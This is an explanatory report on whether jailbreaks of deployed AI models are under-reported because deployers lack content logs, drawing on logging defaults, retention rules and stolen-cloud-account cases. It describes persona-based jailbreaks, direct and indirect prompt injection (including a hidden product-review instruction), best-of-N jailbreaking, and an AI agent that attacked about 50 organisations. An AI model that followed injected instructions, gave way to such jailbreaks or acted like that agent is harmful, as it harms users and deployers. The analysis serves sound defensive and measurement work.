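# Are jailbreaks of deployed AI systems under-reported because organisations do not log them?

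## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Companies build these models into customer-service chats, search tools and office software, often by paying for access to another company's model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the company that builds the product adds its own rules, such as discussing only the goods on sale. A jailbreak occurs when a user gets the model to produce something these safeguards should prevent.

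Security practitioners often say that organisations report few jailbreaks because they keep no records that would reveal them. *The Bypass Vocabulary* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes the pattern that a jailbreak leaves in a session (a refusal, a reworded request, then an answer) and asserts that most teams do not log the signals needed to see it. The security site SnailSploit treats the absence of documented AI incidents as evidence of low detection. That absence does not by itself show low detection, because it would also result if few attacks succeeded or if organisations found attacks and did not disclose them.

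### Who sees what

When an online garden furniture shop puts an AI assistant in a chat window on its site, the customer who types into the window is the user. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that builds a model into its own product or internal tool. The company that developed the model, or that hosts it for others, is the provider. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus ran on Claude, a model developed by Anthropic. In that case, Amazon is the deployer and Anthropic is the provider.

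When the customer asks where an order is, the shop's software puts a system prompt before the question. This is a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see. The software may also add other material, such as the order record or a page of product reviews. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces prompt injection to this mixing of instructions and data.

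The customer sees only the messages shown in the chat. The shop's software handles every message in both directions, and the shop also sees orders, refunds and the monthly bill for model use, none of which pass through the model. The provider's machines process the same text as the shop's software, and the provider may be able to compare traffic from many deployers. But the provider does not usually learn whether the shop honoured a discount code that the assistant made up.

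A system can process a message without storing it. A content log stores the text of prompts and responses. A metadata log records that an account called the model at a certain time, but not the text. Products differ in what they log by default and in their retention periods, meaning how long they keep a log before deleting it.

European law uses some of the same words differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the EU AI Act's definitions, a provider can be anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A shop that brands its own assistant may therefore legally be a provider, and a "downstream provider" if it integrates somebody else's model. Anyone who compares counts of incidents "reported by providers" has to check which sense applies.

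### Jailbreaks, injections and incidents

A prompt attack is any input written to make a model break the rules set by its provider or deployer. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both prompt attacks. A customer jailbreaks the furniture shop's assistant, for example, if they get it to give instructions that the model's safety training should have made it withhold.

A persona-based attack is a jailbreak that works through a role. The customer might ask the assistant to speak as a character in a story who has no rules, or might claim to be a licensed tester to whom the rules do not apply. According to NIST, this can work because training pushes a model both to follow the user's instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a role brings these two aims into conflict. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord,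 websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly by the tags and labels on the sharing platforms. The earliest and most widespread family mainly told ChatGPT to become another character and repeated that this character need not obey the rules. Another declared the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules. However, people also use roles for ordinary purposes. Most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to harmless prompts for games and stories, so a request to play a part is weak evidence of an attack.

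Some jailbreaks do not use role-play. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites research in which emotional appeals, claims of authority and logical justification raised the success rate.

Prompt injection means instructions that override the deployer's own. In the direct form, the user types them. For example, a customer tells a shop's assistant that its earlier instructions no longer hold and asks for help with a Python program, which is harmless but outside the assistant's intended use. In the indirect form, the instructions are in material that the model reads. A seller might hide a line in a product review that tells any AI system to recommend the seller's chairs, and the assistant reads it when a customer asks for a summary of the reviews. The user may not notice such an attack, which NIST points out comes from a third party and often harms the user.

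Sources draw the boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injections differently, which affects any count. NIST places both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections within a wider class of direct prompting attacks, while OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. A survey that follows OWASP will count a persona-based jailbreak as a prompt injection. OWASP also includes inputs that change the model's behaviour by accident. The definition of a prompt attack used here excludes these inputs because nobody wrote them for that purpose.

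An attempt is an attack that somebody sent, and a success is an attempt after which the model did what it should have refused. Shen and colleagues applied a strict test, in which the response had to answer the forbidden question and a reply that only described the subject counted as a failure. Even so, some of the responses counted as successes would have happened without the attack. In their control runs, the version of GPT-3.5 they tested answered about 41% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak, against 69% on average with one. These percentages come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones, but counts of successes can still include answers the model would have given anyway.

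"Incident" is the least precise of these terms. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event that causes actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of rights, and calls an event that could have led to harm a hazard. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower still. A customer who coaxes forbidden text out of the furniture assistant, reads it and closes the window may have caused no incident under either definition. Testing the claim about jailbreaks requires a wider definition that counts every successful jailbreak of a deployed system, whether or not harm followed. Some apparent under-reporting disappears under the narrower definitions because there was no harm to report.

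### Three statements in one

The claim has three parts: jailbreaks of deployed AI systems are under-reported, organisations do not log them, and the missing logs cause the under-reporting. Some of these may be true of an organisation when others are not, and each needs different evidence.

Under-reporting is the gap between the incidents that occurred and those that became known outside the organisation. Measuring it requires a count of public reports and an estimate of successful jailbreaks that does not depend on reports, for instance from a sample of real conversations. Such a sample gives a prevalence, which is the share of conversations, users or sessions that involve an attack. Each prevalence figure needs a stated unit because one persistent user can produce hundreds of attacks.

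The public counts are incomplete. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, states that incident databases rely on media coverage and therefore miss incidents that nobody reported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered posts on the platform X about AI systems that schemed against their users, concludes that the true rate of scheming is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can tell by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

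*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 eligible incidents involving AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a mailbox or a command line. All were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of them as attacks on shipped products, and 76 of those demonstrations were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, only 2 were prompt injections. This difference could mean that real injections go unseen, or that they seldom do harm. The paper's replications give some support to the second explanation, because where the reported cause was an untrusted instruction, five current models caused the harm in between 0% and 28% of sessions. The catalogue cannot show which explanation is right, and only 5 of its incidents involved customer-facing agents like the shop's assistant.

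The relevant evidence for missing logs is default settings, contracts, audits, and surveys of what teams store. NIST lists monitoring and logging among its mitigations because they may allow deployers to identify attempted and successful attacks. This supports the usefulness of logs but doesn't show how many deployers have them. What an organisation means by a log also matters. A team could store every conversation in full and still miss jailbreaks because nobody checked the logs for the sequence of refusal, rewording and answer that tianpan.co describes.

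Testing the causal statement requires a comparison, ideally between similar organisations with and without content logs, or within one organisation before and after it switched them on. The comparison would count both the attacks that staff found and the attacks that the organisation made public. If content logs increased the number found but did not change the number published, missing logs would explain why staff miss attacks but not why the organisation under-reports them. Cases in which an organisation confirmed an attack but did not disclose it also count against the causal statement.

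### The reporting chain

A success becomes a public report through the organisation's own records only if it survives four stages:

reported = successes × share recorded × share of those noticed × share confirmed × share disclosed

Each share is a fraction of what remains after the previous stage. "Noticed" means a person or a detector (a program that flags exchanges as likely attacks) picked out the exchange. "Confirmed" means somebody checked the exchange and found that the model had done what it should have refused.

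Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 1,000 jailbreaks succeed against a group of products in a year. The deployers record 40% of them, notice 25% of those recorded, confirm 80% of those noticed and disclose 10% of those confirmed, so the public learns of 8.

| Stage | Share (invented) | Successes left | Lost at this stage | Reports if this share alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
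| Recorded | 40% | 400 | 600 | 20 |
| Noticed | 25% | 100 | 300 | 32 |
| Confirmed | 80% | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Disclosed | 10% | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Most of the losses, 600 of 992, happen because no record exists. If the deployers recorded everything and changed nothing else, reports would rise only from 8 to 20, because most of the additional records would be lost at later stages. If they instead disclosed everything they had already confirmed, reports would rise to 80. Raising the share of cases that pass a stage to 100% multiplies reports by one divided by that share, so better recording can multiply them by at most 2.5 and fuller disclosure by at most 10. With other numbers, better recording could add more reports than fuller disclosure. If an organisation discloses nothing, more logging will not produce any reports by this route.

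The example holds the other shares fixed, but in real organisations they may change as logging improves. Complete records could make it easier to confirm a suspicion, but they could also give a small security team more text than it can read, so that it notices a smaller share than before. Detectors also make errors, which any estimate of the true number of jailbreaks has to correct for.

### Attacks that come to light without a content log

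The chain leaves out other ways that attacks become known. Users, outside researchers and the accounts department can all reveal an attack even if the deployer has stored no conversations. The public total is the number of attacks reported through the chain plus the number revealed in these other ways, with each attack counted once.

Users sometimes publish their own exploits. Fast Company recounts how, in late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its AI sales assistant to agree to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar. In other cases, an unusual transaction reveals the attack. Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, a Russian news item, reports a British shop owner's account of a customer who spent an hour flattering the shop's assistant and talking to it about percentages. The assistant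 then invented an 80% discount code, which the customer used on an £8,000 order. Nobody appears to have verified the account, but a shop owner would notice an order like that even without a transcript.

A bill can also reveal misuse. The security specialist Nik Kale estimates, in an article from the trade publication CIO relayed by SoylentNews, that an ordinary customer-service exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, while a programming request uses more than 2,000. A shop might therefore notice the cost if people were using its assistant as a free coding tool. A single jailbreak that produced one forbidden paragraph would add too little to the monthly total to be noticed.

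Researchers find weaknesses by attacking products themselves. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti tested customer-service assistants over a few weekends and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, which are payments for privately reported flaws. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports a similar claim by Rein Security about a major retailer's assistant. Rein sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result.

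Public claims of a jailbreak need confirmation as much as a detector's alarms do. In spring 2026, viral posts appeared to show McDonald's customer-service assistant debugging Python code. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fraudulent. Chipotle had faced a nearly identical claim in March. It could dismiss the claim without checking any logs because, according to a company spokeswoman, its assistant did not use generative AI.

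This route also misses some jailbreaks, because a user who has found one that works has a reason to keep it quiet. Shen and colleagues saw members of Discord groups ask one another not to spread prompts to public platforms, to avoid detection. The reports that do come out often describe a technique without counting its uses. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak built on nested fictional scenarios that an outside reporter had found to work, with almost the same wording, on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek replied that it considered this a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability; the entries for the six other companies record no statement. The notice establishes that the weakness existed across much of the industry, but stored conversations would be needed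 to find out how many people had used it and against which deployers' products.

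## What is recorded when a deployed model is used

Suppose a customer tells the garden furniture shop's chatbot that a chair arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message passes through several companies' software before an answer appears, and each company can store all, some or none of it. Anyone who later looks for a jailbreak can search only what those companies kept.

### The path of one request

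The shop's application receives the message first. It can store details that the companies handling the message later don't have, such as the customer's account, browser session and past orders. The application then adds the system prompt, the earlier messages and any documents it has looked up. If the developers save only the customer's words and the model's answer, they will have no record of an instruction that somebody hid in one of those documents. In the log, this attack, called an indirect prompt injection, would look like an ordinary question followed by a strange answer.

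Some organisations next send the request through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the models so that one team can control access and spending. A gateway can store the request, the response, the name of the application that sent the request, the score a detector gave the request and whether the gateway blocked it. The deployer holds these records if it runs the gateway itself, but a vendor may hold them if the deployer rents one.

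The request then reaches the hosting service. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers models from several developers and runs them on Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that Bedrock customers can switch on. Each entry gives the time, the account, the region, a request number, the model, the caller's identity, the number of tokens in each direction, and the text of the request and response. The caller here is the shop's software, not the shop's customer. If the software makes every call under one identity, the caller's identity is the same for every customer. The shop can add its own labels to each request, such as a session number, but this field is optional and is the only one that AWS does not fill in automatically. The labels in AWS's sample entry are a team and an environment, which would help with billing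 but would not distinguish customers.

The company that runs a model may log the model's inputs and the results of its own detectors, but the model does not record its inputs. OpenAI keeps logs to monitor abuse of its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. It states that these logs may contain prompts, responses and "classifier outputs", which are the results of detectors. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have no record of its use. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of October 2026, AWS does not share Bedrock customers' content with the companies that developed the models.

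If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, the model's response may include a tool call, which is a structured request for the shop's software to carry out. The payment system records the refund in its log, under its own reference number. An auditor who reads that log can see that the shop paid back £80, but not that the customer talked the assistant into it. To connect the refund to the conversation, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in both logs.

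Finally, the application shows the reply to the customer, sometimes after a filter has shortened or replaced it. The hosting service's log contains what the model wrote, while the application's log may contain only what the customer saw. If a filter replaces a jailbroken reply, staff who read only the application's log could miss that the jailbreak had worked, and staff who read only the hosting service's log could count it without knowing that the output never reached anyone.

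### What can be learned without the text

Some questions need only a record that a call took place. Others need the words, and a few need a different system's records altogether.

| Question | Metadata log | Content log |
|---|---|---|
| Which account called the model, and when? | Yes | Yes, if entries carry the account and time |
| Did use or cost suddenly rise? | Yes, from call and token counts | Yes, but the text is unnecessary |
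| Did one customer send far more messages than others? | Only with a user or session identifier | Only with a user or session identifier |
| Did a user try a persona-based attack? | No | Yes |
| Did the model refuse and then answer a reworded request? | No | Yes, if staff can link the messages of a session |
| Did an instruction come from the user or from a document? | No | Only if the log holds the whole request |
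| Did the model do what it should have refused? | No | Usually, once somebody has judged the response |
| Did the shop honour the discount code? | No | No, this is in the order system |

A metadata log is therefore most useful against attacks that change how much a model is used. AWS gives a sample query that ranks callers by tokens sent, and such a query could expose a stolen account. A customer who rewords a refused request until the model answers would leave only a few calls of ordinary length in the log.

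A deployer can also delete the conversation but keep a detector's score or a record that the model refused. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. With scores alone, a shop could count the exchanges its detector flagged and see whether the number was rising, which could help staff notice an attack. Without the conversations, staff could not confirm that any of those exchanges was a real attack, or run a better detector over last month's conversations.

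### Default settings and retention periods

AWS leaves Bedrock's invocation log off by default. To switch it on, the customer has to set up a storage destination, give Bedrock permission to write to it and choose which kinds of data to record. Without the log, customers have no record of content, only metadata such as the call and token counts listed in an AWS blog post. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that this default left several victims of account theft unable to see what the thieves had asked the models. Prowler, a security-tool vendor, warns that jailbreak attempts may go unnoticed when the log is off. Prowler has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the fields in the log support this one.

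Developers who build their own monitoring face a similar default. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, and many monitoring tools can read it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the number of output tokens as "Recommended", but the messages sent to and returned by the model as "Opt-In". The input messages include earlier tool calls and their results, so a developer who does not opt in loses those from this record too. A team that follows the convention without thinking about jailbreaks will probably log only metadata. The convention does not show how many teams opt in.

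By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. In a 2024 version of *Data input controls and audit*, Anthropic promised to delete business customers' prompts and outputs within 30 days unless the two sides agreed otherwise. On Amazon Bedrock, what AWS itself retains depends on the model. According to the November 2026 edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, for most of OpenAI's models AWS keeps only the traffic that a detector flagged, while for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it keeps all traffic. AWS keeps no traffic for Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Data retention*.

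| Record | Holder | Content stored by default | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock invocation log | Deployer | None | Deployer's choice |
| OpenTelemetry data | Deployer or its monitoring vendor | None | Deployer's choice |
| Bedrock abuse detection, most OpenAI models | AWS | Flagged exchanges | Up to 30 days |
| Bedrock abuse detection, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS | All exchanges | Up to 30 days |
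| OpenAI API abuse monitoring | OpenAI | May include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API (2024 terms) | Anthropic | Prompts and outputs | Deletion within 30 days |

So the claim that organisations do not log jailbreaks may be true of a deployer even when another company holds a full record. That record is of limited help to the deployer. AWS warns that some Bedrock models may retain data for safety review even if the customer has turned off storage for a request, and that the customer cannot retrieve this data through the API. The record also expires. If the furniture shop learns from a viral post that its assistant was jailbroken six weeks ago, a provider that deletes records after 30 days will normally have none left to check.

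Providers also look for different things. Anthropic's newest monitoring system searches for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for stolen credentials. A customer who gets a shop's AI assistant to write a Python program or invent a discount code has broken the shop's rules, but such a system isn't meant to catch that. The provider may store the exchange for a month without anyone having a reason to look at it.

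### Why deployers limit what they keep

Customers type names, addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details into chat windows. A content log is therefore a new store of personal data that the shop has to protect, search when a customer asks for a copy, and eventually delete. A thief who breaks into the log gets all of it. A shop that has never had a serious problem with its assistant may think that keeping the text is riskier than missing a jailbreak.

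Banks, law firms and drug companies are often restricted in who may read the log. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) reports that many customers work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If an outside company stores such material, the customer may have to notify its own clients and update its contracts. These accounts come from large companies that helped Anthropic design a product, so they are better evidence about regulated industries than about the average deployer.

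Content logs also cost money to store, although text is cheap to store. They grow faster than the conversations they record because an application normally sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new message. If each exchange adds 200 words, a conversation of ten exchanges is 2,000 words long, but a log of every full request and response holds 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 words, before counting the system prompt. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, expects the extra storage fees under its new system to be "immaterial". That is a seller's estimate for 30 days of data, but it suggests that storage alone seldom explains a missing log. The staff time needed to secure and read a log probably costs more.

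Many organisations also have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider analyses the text and then discards it. On Bedrock, an organisation can set its retention mode to "none" and use a company-wide policy to stop its teams from changing it. If a team then calls a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the request. These settings apply only to the copy that AWS might keep. The customer can still keep its own content log, because invocation logging is a separate setting that writes to the customer's own storage. A zero-retention agreement therefore does not by itself explain why a deployer has no record of a jailbreak.

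Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that detectors still check all traffic in real time for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. However, the provider cannot compare one request with another or go back to the text later to confirm a suspicion.

European law will push some organisations to keep more records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, providers (as the Act defines them) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They would do little to reveal jailbreaks of shopping assistants, which are not normally high-risk.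 Article 12 requires a record of events relevant to risk and monitoring, but there is no general requirement to store the text of every conversation.

### The 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, an unusually open test of how much a provider thinks it needs stored text and how strongly customers resist. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners. Anyone using either had to accept 30-day storage of prompts and outputs on every platform, including Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, with no opt-out.

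Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that requests are retained because some attacks become visible only across several of them. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The model would refuse nearly all of these prompts, and a detector that discards each request after examining it would process them separately. With stored requests to compare, a detector can find that one account sent 300 versions of the same prompt.

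Larger operations spread their work across more agents and sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A thief's requests from a stolen customer account can also look ordinary when viewed one at a time.

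Anthropic explains why stored text should help, but does not say how many attacks its single-request checks had missed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic says only that it must store data for "a meaningful period of time" and does not explain why it chose 30 days. Requests that an attacker spaced over two months would be harder to connect.

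In March, before the change, Anthropic staff sent leadership an internal report on how different retention policies could improve the company's safeguards, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In a report quoted by Metz, Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* answered an order prompted by a reported jailbreak. In it, the company again acknowledged "real costs" but said that retention allowed it to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

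Customers mostly complained about who would hold the data and who might read it. At first, customers using Fable 5 on Bedrock had to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff might review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that this data had stayed with AWS for every earlier model. Anthropic said that its employees could not read retained conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did so. Even so, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch while its lawyers studied the terms, according to Reuters, which cited The Verge. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described the worry that a flagged conversation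 could expose Microsoft's confidential data to a rival, and added that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

Competition added to the pressure. In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its most advanced models without keeping customers' prompts and outputs, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened it for public testing in late November. Customers now store prompts and responses in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated software scans this data for patterns of misuse, and on Bedrock and Google Cloud the cloud company runs it. Metz reports that the scans are occasional and last 15 minutes.

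If a scan finds something, the customer receives a "Safety Case", which according to Pogorelec contains no prompts or responses. The customer's staff can then look up the stored conversations and decide what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data.

Customers who use the new system must still keep 30 days of text, though they can now keep it themselves, so headlines saying that Anthropic had dropped the rule overstated the change. Eligible customers could have zero retention for a limited time while they moved over, but only for internal business applications, unless a product built on Claude extended the option to its business customers. As of 24 November, Anthropic's default for the whole class, by then up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, was still to store text for at least 30 days. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable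 model use* noted that the rule did not cover other Claude models, including the latest Opus. A furniture shop whose assistant runs on one of those models would have seen no change.

Under the June rule, Anthropic could flag a suspicious exchange, have a reviewer read it and confirm an attack without the customer's help. For companies that adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, software still flags exchanges, but only the customer can confirm an attack. Help Net Security observes that customers now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves. A bank with a trained security team may do this better than Anthropic could, because its staff know which requests are normal for the bank. A customer that does not review its alerts will have 30 days of complete records and a list of probable attacks, but no confirmed cases.

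### Logs with gaps

A deployer that has switched on content logging may still not record every conversation. Bedrock's invocation log covers only calls made through one of the service's entry points, bedrock-runtime. AWS states that the log does not currently capture calls through another, bedrock-mantle, although applications can send the same kinds of request to both. If one of the shop's teams built its assistant on bedrock-mantle, its conversations would be missing from the log, and the security team might not know. If that assistant used Fable 5, AWS could hold up to 30 days of the missing text.

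Other gaps come from the settings. Customers turn on logging separately in each of AWS's geographic regions, so an application that runs in two regions needs two configurations. They also choose whether to record text, images, video or embeddings, which are numerical representations of content. A shop that records only text would have no copy of an image containing a hidden instruction. Requests and responses larger than 100 KB do not fit in the ordinary log entry and go to a separate storage location, if the customer has provided one. Very long conversations and questions submitted with large documents are more likely to exceed that limit than short queries.

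These gaps can mislead investigators more than a missing log would, because a company that searches an incomplete log and finds nothing may report in good faith that no attack took place. If it had no content log, it would know that it couldn't say whether anyone had jailbroken its assistant.

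## Stolen Amazon Bedrock accounts, with and without prompt logs

In 2024, thieves used stolen cloud credentials to run models on Amazon Bedrock at the account owners' expense. The security company Permiso investigated several of these thefts at its clients, none of whom had a content log. It then set up a decoy account with content logging switched on. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, published that October, describes both the client cases and the decoy, allowing a rare comparison of the same kind of abuse with and without a record of the text.

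### What the clients could see

Software can identify itself to AWS with an access key, a pair of codes that works like a username and password. Developers sometimes accidentally publish a key in code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Permiso first saw someone misuse Bedrock through a client's exposed key on 20 February 2024 and saw several more cases in the following months. Nearly all of them began with a key on GitHub.

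The thieves' calls left entries in CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in an account. Each entry gives the time, the access key, the caller's IP address and software, and the model. An entry from July 2024, reproduced by Permiso, shows that AWS refused a call to Claude 3 Sonnet because the account had no access to that model. Thieves could then request access on a form that asked for the company's name, its website and a reason for the request.

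CloudTrail logs only metadata. If it shows an unfamiliar address using an old key to call a model that nobody at the company uses, the account's owner has good reason to suspect theft. But to see what the thief asked the model, the clients would have needed Bedrock's content log, which is off by default.

Some of Permiso's clients may have had no obvious reason to turn on prompt logging. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in several later thefts investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the victim's AI services were off until the thieves turned them on. A company that has never used Bedrock is unlikely to have set up logging for it. Permiso does not say whether its clients had built anything on Bedrock, so the missing logs are weak evidence about how deployers monitor their own products.

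### The bait key

In June 2024 Permiso set up a honeypot, a decoy account for watching attackers. On 25 June it put the account's access key in a file on GitHub. Attackers tried the key within minutes, and over the next six weeks callers from twelve networks tried to use Bedrock with it.

On 5 August one of them began making thousands of calls. Over two days the account handled more than 75,000 successful calls, almost all from a single address in Moldova. According to Krebs on Security, the experiment cost Permiso $3,500, most of it for these calls, which works out at less than five cents per call. Krebs also wrote that a sex-chat service began using the key within minutes, but Permiso's timeline shows only the first attempts happening that quickly and puts the surge six weeks later.

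The content log showed that somebody was running a chat service whose users talked to AI characters, and was passing their messages to Claude through Permiso's account. Almost all of the conversations were sexual role-play, and a small share involved the sexual abuse of children. The service used common jailbreaks to get answers that Claude would normally refuse to give. Ian Ahl, who led the research, told Krebs that a typical jailbreak set up a specific scenario, such as a writer doing research for a book, which makes it a persona-based attack.

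A Bedrock call succeeds when it returns a response, even a refusal, so the 75,000 calls can't be read as 75,000 successful jailbreaks. Permiso does not say how many of the responses were refusals, and Ahl said that much of the role-play was harmless. Each new message in a conversation normally makes a separate call, so the number of people involved could have been far smaller than the number of calls. Permiso published no count of jailbreaks, which would have required someone to judge the responses.

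The text did not show who ran the service either. Many of the characters matched those on a public role-play site, but the site denied any connection with the thefts. It told SC Media that its characters turn up in prompts everywhere because it has the largest open collection of them (*‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*). Ahl conceded that the match was hard to treat as solid evidence.

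### How AWS responded

AWS noticed the exposed key on the day Permiso published it and sent a warning. On 1 August it warned Permiso again and restricted what the key could do, but at that time the restrictions did not cover Bedrock. It blocked the account's use of Bedrock on 6 August, about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first malicious use.

AWS replied that its services were working as designed and that the researchers had "deliberately disregarded security best practices". It had told them about the exposed key, and they had chosen to do nothing. This is a fair objection to using the 42 days as a measure of how long such thefts normally last, since a customer who read the first warning could have disabled the key the same day. It is a weaker objection to what Permiso found in the prompts. On 2 October, the day before Permiso's report came out, AWS also changed its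 restrictions to block calls to Bedrock models from a key it knew to be exposed.

The warnings Permiso and Krebs describe concerned an exposed key and possible use by an unauthorised person. AWS could act on that without establishing that anyone had jailbroken Claude. Permiso later gave the full logs to AWS and Anthropic. AWS's security team replied that the jailbreaks were not specific to Bedrock, and Anthropic said it already knew of the techniques and was working on fixes.

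### A stolen key or a jailbreak

Permiso's clients could find out that someone had stolen a key, but not whether the thief had jailbroken a model. A client listing its security incidents for the year would have recorded this one as a compromised account or fraudulent charges. A researcher counting jailbreaks would have missed it even if the client had published the list. Without content logs, an organisation can therefore detect and report an incident without knowing that it involved a jailbreak.

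Victims who had not logged prompts could not safely have guessed what the thieves were asking for. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes similar thefts in which the security company could read the prompts. Sysdig detected more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024, and classed about 95% of the content as role-play. But one thief was apparently a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a diploma project, a chatbot that would give students their timetables and grades. Another wanted to cheat at a puzzle. In CloudTrail, the student's calls and a role-player's would both appear as a stolen key calling a Claude model, even though the student did not need a jailbreak. The 95% figure does not measure jailbreaking either, because role-play can stay within a model's rules.

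Some resellers of stolen access avoided accounts with content logging, so rates of jailbreaking measured in logged accounts may not hold for the others.

The comparison has several weaknesses as a test of the under-reporting claim. Permiso does not say how many clients were affected. Nobody could read the clients' prompts, so their thieves may not have been doing what the honeypot's thieves did. Permiso also sells detection of this kind of abuse and set up the honeypot to learn about it, whereas a client with the same transcripts might have kept them private. The case therefore supports the view that content logs help an organisation confirm a jailbreak, but it provides no evidence that an ordinary company would then disclose it.

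Content logs matter more when a product's own customers misuse it than they did in the Bedrock thefts. CloudTrail can show that a thief is calling the model directly, from an unfamiliar address and often in huge volumes. When a customer jailbreaks the garden furniture shop's assistant, CloudTrail records only ordinary calls from the shop's own software.

### Stolen access since 2024

Thefts of this kind have become larger and better organised. Google published a report on them on 2 November 2026. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat-intelligence group, said the group had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year but now saw a whole ecosystem, according to the Polish business article *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* on Infor.pl. Some criminals now specialise in breaking into companies' accounts, while others pool the stolen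 access and sell it to subscribers.

One such reseller, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. Help Net Security reports that a thief supplying it made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is almost $2 a call, about forty times what Permiso paid in 2024, which suggests customers were sending much longer requests or using more expensive models.

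Published reports of these thefts give more detail about cost than about what the requests contained. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case reported by the security company CrowdStrike. The thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed them down. CrowdStrike thought that many came from the thief's own customers, because they varied in length and went to several models in several regions. A metadata log could provide all of these details. The article does not reveal what the customers asked for, or whether they used jailbreaks to get it.

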